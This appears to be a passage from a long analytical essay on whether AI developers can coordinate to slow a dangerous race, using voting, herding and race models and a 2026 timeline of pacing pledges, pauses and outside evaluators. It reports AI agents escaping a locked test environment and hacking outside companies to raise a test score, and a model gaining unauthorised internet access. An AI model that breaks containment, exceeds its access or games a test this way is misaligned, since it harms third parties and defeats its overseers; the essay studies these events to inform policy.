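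It is not obvious who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting it to those able to take the step would exclude people who lack the ability only because they thought the step was a bad idea and never prepared for it. In AI, this would exclude every company and researcher that stayed away from the most powerful systems out of fear, so the voters would lean towards building. They also question whether to include a party that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

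National law can provide a single decision maker for the companies within one country. But if each government decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse also occurs among governments, and the most permissive government determines the outcome, just as the most optimistic company would without national law.

### Is acting alone usually a mistake?

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the others with access presumably thought the leak would do harm. A principle of conformity might have kept him quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises this objection and notes that the 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues itself concedes that history may not favour the principle.

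Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also argue that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Today's scientists win prizes for being first, and may need to defer more.

History is also a poor guide to extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a mistake that killed everyone. Letting mavericks try things works well when others can repair the damage. It makes sense for AI developers to give the unilateralist's curse far more weight when deciding whether to build something with irreversible effects than when deciding whether to publish a warning.

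### Why voting may hide what people know

If laboratories with the same goal set up a panel with the power to approve systems, they might still not vote according to their evidence.

Suppose a release requires yes votes from all five laboratories on the panel. A system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each laboratory's test is right 80 percent of the time, and everyone considers the two possible mistakes equally bad. One laboratory gets an alarming test result. Its vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote for release. If they vote according to their tests, then four tests were reassuring and only one was alarming, so the system is about 98 percent likely to be safe. The laboratory therefore votes for release despite its own result.

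The others can reason the same way, which makes their votes less informative. In equilibrium, a laboratory with a reassuring test result always votes for release, and one with an alarming result votes for release 56 percent of the time. The panel approves 11 percent of dangerous systems and blocks 37 percent of safe ones. Under majority rule, the laboratories would have no reason to ignore their tests, and both error rates would be 6 percent.

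Feddersen and Pesendorfer discovered this effect in a model of juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They showed that requiring unanimity can make both kinds of error common, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In the example, a panel of five laboratories would approve 11 percent of dangerous systems, and a panel of ten would approve 13 percent.

The result is less troubling when releasing a dangerous system is much worse than blocking a safe one. If it is nine times as bad, laboratories with alarming test results vote for release only 18 percent of the time. The panel then approves about 0.5 percent of dangerous systems but blocks 59 percent of safe ones. If four votes out of five were enough, the laboratories could vote honestly, and the panel would approve 0.7 percent of dangerous systems and block 26 percent of safe ones. Unanimity therefore isn't always the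 most sensible rule, even for people who are very afraid of disaster.

### Can the members simply talk first?

Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added communication to the jury model. Members hold a nonbinding straw poll before the real vote. If they all want the same thing, they have an incentive to report their evidence honestly, and they then agree on the verdict. The five laboratories that are equally concerned about both mistakes would then have an error rate of only 6 percent for each, even if the final vote had to be unanimous.

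Talk is less reliable when panel members need different amounts of evidence to approve a system, as laboratories with different priors do. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) illustrates the problem with three jurors, and the example applies equally to a panel of three laboratories. Two cautious laboratories would approve a system only if all three tests were reassuring, while a bolder third would approve it if at least one was.

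Suppose the bold laboratory's own test was alarming. If approval must be unanimous, its report matters only when the other two tests were reassuring. In that case, the laboratory wants the system approved, but the cautious laboratories will agree only if it says its own test was reassuring too, so it lies. The lie carries no risk because the laboratory can still vote against approval if the other tests turn out to be alarming as well.

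Majority rule can discourage the lie if the laboratories are unsure how cautious the others are. If the other two are both bold and both have alarming results, a false report would persuade them to approve a system that the liar itself considers too dangerous, and the liar could not outvote them. With tests that are right 80 percent of the time, all three can report honestly if each thinks the chance that any other is cautious is between 36 and 64 percent.

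Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that unanimity can support fully honest discussion only if it is common knowledge that the members always want the same decision. They also conclude that making members declare their biases before a debate discourages honest sharing. This is a problem for AI developers because several company leaders have already published their estimates of the danger, so their rivals can guess which side they will take.

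These results assume that members can lie about their test results. If members can withhold results but not fake them, unanimity may be the best rule for getting them to share information, because a cautious laboratory can block any release until it has seen the others' results. Laboratories therefore have good reason to settle how they will prove their results before debating how many votes a release should need.

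### How people vote in experiments

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people voted on which of two jars they had, after each member drew a ball that pointed to the correct jar 70 percent of the time. Under unanimity, one option needed every vote, so any one member could impose the other. The theory predicts that members whose ball favours that other option will vote against their ball 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent in groups of six. They actually did so 36 and 48 percent of the time.

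Many people therefore voted strategically, though those in the larger groups did so less than predicted. But the groups made the error equivalent to convicting an innocent person less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. This somewhat favours unanimity for a panel that mainly wants to avoid approving a dangerous system.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. When people could talk first, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. People mostly used their messages to reveal what they knew, even in groups with conflicting interests, where theory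 predicts more deception.

This is encouraging, but the participants could send messages for free. When messages cost money, people talk less, and the differences between rules return. Competing laboratories would give away secrets by talking openly, so a panel of them may behave more like the groups that couldn't talk.

### When a rival's release looks like evidence of safety

Laboratories rarely decide at the same time, so one that decides later can see what others have released and may reasonably wonder whether they know something it doesn't.

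Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) illustrates how this can go wrong with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person who has heard that A is better chooses first. The second person sees this choice, which cancels out their own information, so they follow general opinion and choose A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and chooses A for the same reason. Everybody ends up at A, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B.

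Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently analysed the same effect in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. Suppose laboratories decide in turn whether to release similar systems. The systems are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each laboratory's test is right 70 percent of the time, and both mistakes are equally bad. Laboratory 1 follows its test. Laboratory 2 follows its own test if it agrees with Laboratory 1's choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both release, Laboratory 3 puts the chance that the systems are safe at 57 percent even if its own test indicated danger. It therefore releases, and so does every laboratory after it, regardless of their test results.

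If the systems are dangerous, there is about a 25 percent chance that a long line of laboratories copying each other will end up releasing them. Three laboratories that voted on their test results would be wrong only 22 percent of the time, so they can do better than a hundred that copy each other.

Cascades break easily because ten releases in a row contain no more information than the first two. The later laboratories were only following the earlier ones. If one more laboratory published an alarming result from a test of the same quality, a laboratory with an alarming result of its own would put the chance of safety at 36 percent and not release.

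In an AI race, a release should be even weaker evidence of safety than in this example. A company may have released its system because it feared falling behind or thought the danger was remote, rather than because its tests went well. Outsiders are also more likely to see the systems that companies release than the ones they shelve. A laboratory that overlooks these points will be too reassured by its rivals' releases. Months of harmless use after a release are better evidence about the safety of that system, but much weaker evidence about a more capable one.

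### When the most reckless player sets the pace

Unlike the altruists in the unilateralist's curse, AI developers compete. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models several players who each decide how much to restrict a new technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody can locate beforehand, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

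Polborn gives catastrophe a payoff of −1, surviving without winning a payoff of 0, and winning a payoff of π, which can differ between players. If m is the most reckless level anyone has chosen and F(m) is the chance that it lies past the threshold, a player with a probability s of winning expects

(1 − F(m))·s·π − F(m).

A player who is more careful than the most reckless one lowers s without lowering F(m), so it gives up some of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they therefore all choose the same level, even if some would prefer more caution. Whether that level is stable depends only on the player with the highest π, because that player will want to go further if anyone does.

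The maximum level of recklessness is always an equilibrium. A safer one may also exist, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that people in games like this would settle on the best equilibrium. Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, in which students ended up choosing 1, suggests otherwise. The following table gives the risk of catastrophe in the *safest* equilibrium, using Polborn's formula for a case in which risk rises in proportion to recklessness and the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from catastrophe.

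| Number of players | A 10% advantage in power gives a 57% chance of beating one rival | A 10% advantage gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, two competing developers would accept a 42 percent risk of a disaster ten times as bad as victory is good, while a developer with no rival would take no risk.

In Polborn's model, the risk falls as more players join, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, more actors make disaster more likely. The results differ because Polborn's players all agree on the risk, and the table holds the most reckless player's values fixed. In reality, a new competitor might be more reckless or more mistaken than any existing one. Polborn's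 later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that extra firms make AI more dangerous because they spread scarce resources more thinly.

### High stakes or low estimates?

A developer can be reckless because it badly wants to win or because it thinks the risk is small. Polborn's model covers only the first reason, but it is easy to extend to the second. Suppose two players both value winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, but A thinks every level of recklessness is only a quarter as dangerous as B does. In the less decisive of the two contests in the table, A becomes more reckless until it estimates the risk at 7 percent, and B has to match it despite estimating the risk at 27 percent. If they agreed about the danger, A would have to value winning more than six times as highly to push B that far.

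Other developers' caution can stop a laboratory that has underestimated the risk, but it may not stop one that is determined to win. Suppose a laboratory gets a reassuring result from a test that is right 80 percent of the time, then learns that four equally accurate, independent tests were alarming. If it considered danger and safety equally likely before any of the tests, it should now put the chance of danger at about 98 percent. A laboratory that was building only because it had underestimated the risk should welcome this information and stop. One that is determined to win may still go ahead, and if its rivals have paused because of their results, it will see that it has no competition. Pooling evidence and voting can correct mistaken estimates, but a developer with too much to gain needs different incentives.

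Even great caution about the stakes can't make up for a bad estimate. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn writes that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided not to proceed if the chance was above about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misunderstood one ingredient.

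In practice, the two causes are hard to separate. A company that would gain a lot from winning also has a motive to believe the risk is low, and may not notice how much that motive has influenced its estimate.

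## What did the calls for a slower pace in 2026 show?

In 2026 several of the companies with the most to gain from winning the AI race called for a slower pace, and some of them slowed down for a few weeks. What they said and did between June and early December is a rough test of whether conflicting interests, private information, different beliefs or doubts about rivals keep developers from coordinating.

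### From June to the open letter

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

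On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording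 and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

### One Saturday in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already put the danger in the news. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that was more capable but no worse behaved could take over the entire internet.

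In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

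In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) describes the next nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

Objections came just as quickly. Late that night David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show they only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to its own advantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

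Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

China's government objected to the essay for a different reason. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind.

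### Pauses, promises and new models

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that "temporary pace changes" were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

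On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) explains that the accord calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but mostly leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start". The same day, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant.

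The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft.

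On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the second proposal, which could stop a company that fails to show its system is safe. Whether it would do so depends on who decides which safeguards are sufficient.

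### Which acts cost anything?

A developer's sacrifice is evidence that it wants a slower race only to the extent that a developer who didn't want one would have acted differently.

| Act | What it cost | Why a company might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing Amodei's essay | Almost nothing | The public and Congress were alarmed |
| Signing the White House accord | Little | It could help to avoid stricter laws |
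| OpenAI putting off its sale of shares | Access to public investors for a while | It could raise money privately |
| OpenAI's pauses | About two weeks of some work, then 11 days of its most advanced work | It had security failures to fix |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Better security also protects its own secrets |

OpenAI lost time by pausing in September, but any competent company might stop a system that had reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI takes containment seriously than that it wants to slow the race. OpenAI's decision to put off its share sale is ambiguous too. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

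Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei said Anthropic had no incident to respond to. He also pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which is another real sacrifice.

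The delay fits poorly with the two-laboratory race, in which a laboratory that holds back alone removes none of the danger. It fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader can reduce the danger by itself. Anthropic was probably the leader, since the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first in November. But a company that has just released the best model can also delay more easily than its rivals. Outsiders have only Anthropic's statement about when pretraining would otherwise have started.

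The delay also gives rivals little evidence about the danger itself. Amodei says no alarming discovery prompted it, so a rival that thought the risk was small has no new reason to change its mind. OpenAI's July disclosure was more useful because it embarrassed the company and described something that had happened on other companies' servers, where the victims could check it. Amodei's essay refers to an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Amodei also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

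Even so, rivals may have learned of the evidence late. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had reasons for concern that its competitors and the government could not consider until after the break-in. Better communication between companies wouldn't have helped much if OpenAI's own leaders were ignoring the warnings.

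Some frank warnings, however, require little sacrifice from a company. Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors, leaked in September, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lays out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so including the warning may be safer for Anthropic than leaving it out.

### What did everyone come to know?

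John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The exchange on 12 September came about as close to common knowledge as is practically possible. Four rivals made public statements about the same essay within nine hours, and each could see that the others were reading those statements. This avoided the problem in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, where neither player can be sure that the last message arrived.

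The calls made a shared wish for a slower pace common knowledge, but they left out how much slower, from what date and who would go first. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". Altman wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast it otherwise would have been, so a rival can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping to this. The November releases don't settle the question either. The September agreement may have delayed them, or they may have come exactly when the companies had always planned.

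Vague wording may have made agreement possible. On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later they both signed the same statement. People or companies that disagree about the danger can support the same limits when those limits don't yet have numbers. They may find out how much they disagree only when someone proposes the numbers.

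The July letter may have strengthened one reason to doubt that developers will coordinate. It stated that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside it that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Readers learn that the signatories want a joint slowdown but expect everyone to keep building until they get one.

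Zuckerberg's objection was as public as the endorsements. Suppose each of the four companies that backed pacing thinks each of the other three is 90 percent likely to hold back, but Meta only 20 percent likely. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all four others hold back is about 15 percent. If the payoffs are the same as in the two-laboratory race and a single company that keeps building ruins the pause, holding back makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is above 43 percent. If Meta were too far behind to matter, a risk of about 13 percent would be enough. Whether the agreement could lead to restraint may depend less on what the four leaders promise each other than on how dangerous they think Meta's systems are. Meta's position isn't entirely clear, since its chief scientist signed the July letter and the company signed the White House accord.

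Shulman thinks many developers would prefer a slower race, and Barnett disagrees. Barnett suggested in 2025 that if companies really felt trapped in the race, they would lobby for international limits while continuing to move as fast as possible. In 2026 some of them did roughly that. This favours Shulman's view, unless those companies mainly wanted to restrain their rivals.

### Safety warning or business plan?

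Sacks's dare is a less fair test of sincerity than it sounds. A developer in an assurance game wants everyone to slow down but will not slow down alone, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose a sincere company would slow down alone 30 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely at the start, slowing down would raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 86 percent, while not slowing down would lower it only to 42 percent. Anthropic's delay is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than months of waiting for Congress would have been of insincerity.

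Companies that want to slow down together also have an innocent reason to involve the government. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging". But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company can delay its own model without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did, but it risks breaking competition law if it agrees with competitors on how fast to develop.

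There is still evidence of self-interest. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". If all the leading companies slowed down equally, those in front would stay in front. A company trying to protect its position would want this, but a sincere company would also need it, because its rivals won't accept a plan that makes them fall behind. The proposal alone is therefore not enough to tell the two motives apart.

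Berkowitz suggests another motive, almost the opposite of Sacks's. With elections approaching, legislators had begun to see an advantage in cracking down on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Companies might avoid much tougher limits by supporting moderate ones. Executives with this motive could welcome the White House accord, which requires little of them, but they would have less reason to support a binding speed limit. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would set such a limit and require audits, so avoiding regulation can't be Anthropic's only aim.

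Chinese critics had better grounds for distrust than Sacks did. A warning is more credible when the person giving it also accepts the caution they ask for, and the chip restrictions Amodei wanted would slow only China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

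In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that weren't slowing down would overtake them. Chip controls protect that lead and so give American companies more room to slow down. This argument probably won't persuade Beijing, because China would have to trust the United States to use the extra time for safety rather than to secure its advantage. A Chinese official could agree with everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse those terms.

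### Did governments dispute the danger or the price of avoiding it?

Trump gave both kinds of reason for not slowing down. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is a claim about the value of winning, and "hoax" is a claim about the risk. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent may prefer to race, just like one that puts it at 1 percent, if it thinks winning is half as good as catastrophe is bad. With those values, it would prefer joint restraint only if it put the risk above 33 percent.

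Trump's later remarks suggest that the risk wasn't the only issue. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Trump no longer dismissed the danger entirely, but he still wasn't willing to give up much to reduce it. This would make sense for someone who cares a great deal about beating China, or for someone who still thinks the risk is small but has noticed that voters disagree.

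China's leaders were quicker to acknowledge the danger in public. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. But a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, so Xi's statements, like Amodei's, don't prove that he is sincere. Restraint by Chinese developers would make Xi's statements more credible.

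The two governments did agree at the September summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent later said they also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. In September, he had said that a pause was impossible because the Chinese wouldn't join. But sharing warnings does not by itself slow development. By 17 November, just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

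Amodei suggested working towards agreements with China in order of difficulty. Banning uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest, common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both countries slow down, since their relative positions would hardly change. If only one slows down, the other gains an advantage.

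How much the companies need China depends on how long safety work will take. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than American companies' lead, which is usually 6 to 12 months at most, so even his plan would need China's cooperation for part of that time unless chip controls lengthened the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. This disagreement about facts rather than goals leads to very different policies.

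Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Chinese officials interpreted a call for pacing as a plan to contain China, so they might interpret an American pause combined with chip controls the same way. But a pause would require a far greater sacrifice than publishing an essay, and would give China a chance to show whether it prefers joint restraint to taking the lead.

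## What would make warnings believable and joint caution stable?

No single remedy deals with all four obstacles to coordination: conflicting interests, private information, different priors and doubt about what rivals will do.

### How soon do rivals have to notice?

A company that fears a rival is racing in secret has good reason not to slow down. This fear doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. They also study a version in which a rival finds out about a firm's new AI model only when the firm deploys it, a lag L after developing it internally. A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground for the whole lag. Once the rival notices, both race at top speed, so the rival never makes up the lost distance, which is (1 − g)L if safety research advances at speed g.

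In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing together was worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never notices. If the rival notices after a delay, the value is between these two, so secret racing is better than pacing only when the delay exceeds some limit. The table below gives these limits using Fudenberg and Koh's formula, assuming the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. To convert the model's time units into months, it also assumes that two racing firms would double their profits in a year.

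| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 1.5 months |
| 0.7 | 3.4 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 10.5 months |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

The months are only illustrative, since the firms in this example are so impatient that they value a dollar earned a year from now at about 12 cents. The informative part is the pattern, in which transparency matters most at intermediate risk. Even there, racing together is an equilibrium at every detection lag, so faster detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

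This version of the model assumes that a system endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. But Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks of losing control may arise while a company is using a system internally, long before release. It adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much too early for tests on finished systems to have caught it. If Apollo is right, a long lag hides the danger as well as the race.

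### When it is better not to know

Seeing a rival's capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two competitors who are randomly assigned capabilities and then decide how much performance to give up for safety. Depending on the version of the model, they know both capabilities, only their own, or neither.

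Developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but if they learn that they are close, each has a strong reason to cut corners. The balance between these effects depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that making developers' positions public increases the danger, but in their model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues find that openness is usually safer when luck plays a larger part, since competitors who don't know where they stand keep taking risks that they would avoid if they knew they were far apart.

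They cite the Manhattan Project as an example of the harm ignorance can do. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason the US government pressed on with the bomb despite some physicists' fears about its safety.

The leading American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, so telling them exactly how close they are could be a mistake if a small lead decides the race.

The apparent contradiction with Fudenberg and Koh arises because the two models give competitors different opportunities to respond. Emery and colleagues' competitors choose once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, which is the only reason seeing each other helps them. Developers would therefore be safest if they could see whether rivals were keeping to an agreed pace, but not exactly how far each had got. An outside evaluator could report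 that a company is within a limit without revealing how far within. Released products would still show roughly where each company stands, but not what it is holding back.

### How an intermediary turns talk into evidence

An evaluator with access to a laboratory's records can report how many tests the laboratory ran and how many raised an alarm, which a warning alone may not reveal. If a laboratory has reported nothing, the evaluator can also say whether it has no result or is hiding one. Rivals get this evidence without the laboratory having to hand over its model.

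But rivals have to trust the evaluator. In the earlier example, a genuine alarm from Laboratory A's only test raised Laboratory B's estimate of the danger from 20 to 43 percent. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the evaluator would confirm whatever A wanted, it should raise its estimate only to 29 percent. This small doubt removes more than half of the increase because genuine alarms are rare, while a compliant evaluator could issue an alarm whenever A wanted one.

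METR had already acted as an intermediary between rivals early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The terms were less favorable in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

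On 15 October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact sensitive information.

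The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a rival would need to know to judge whether Anthropic was pacing. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

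That reason is sensible but awkward, because the other developers are the ones who most need to believe the warning. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, which they couldn't have learned if the company had said nothing.

METR also disagreed in public with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This should somewhat reassure a rival who suspected METR of confirming whatever Anthropic wanted.

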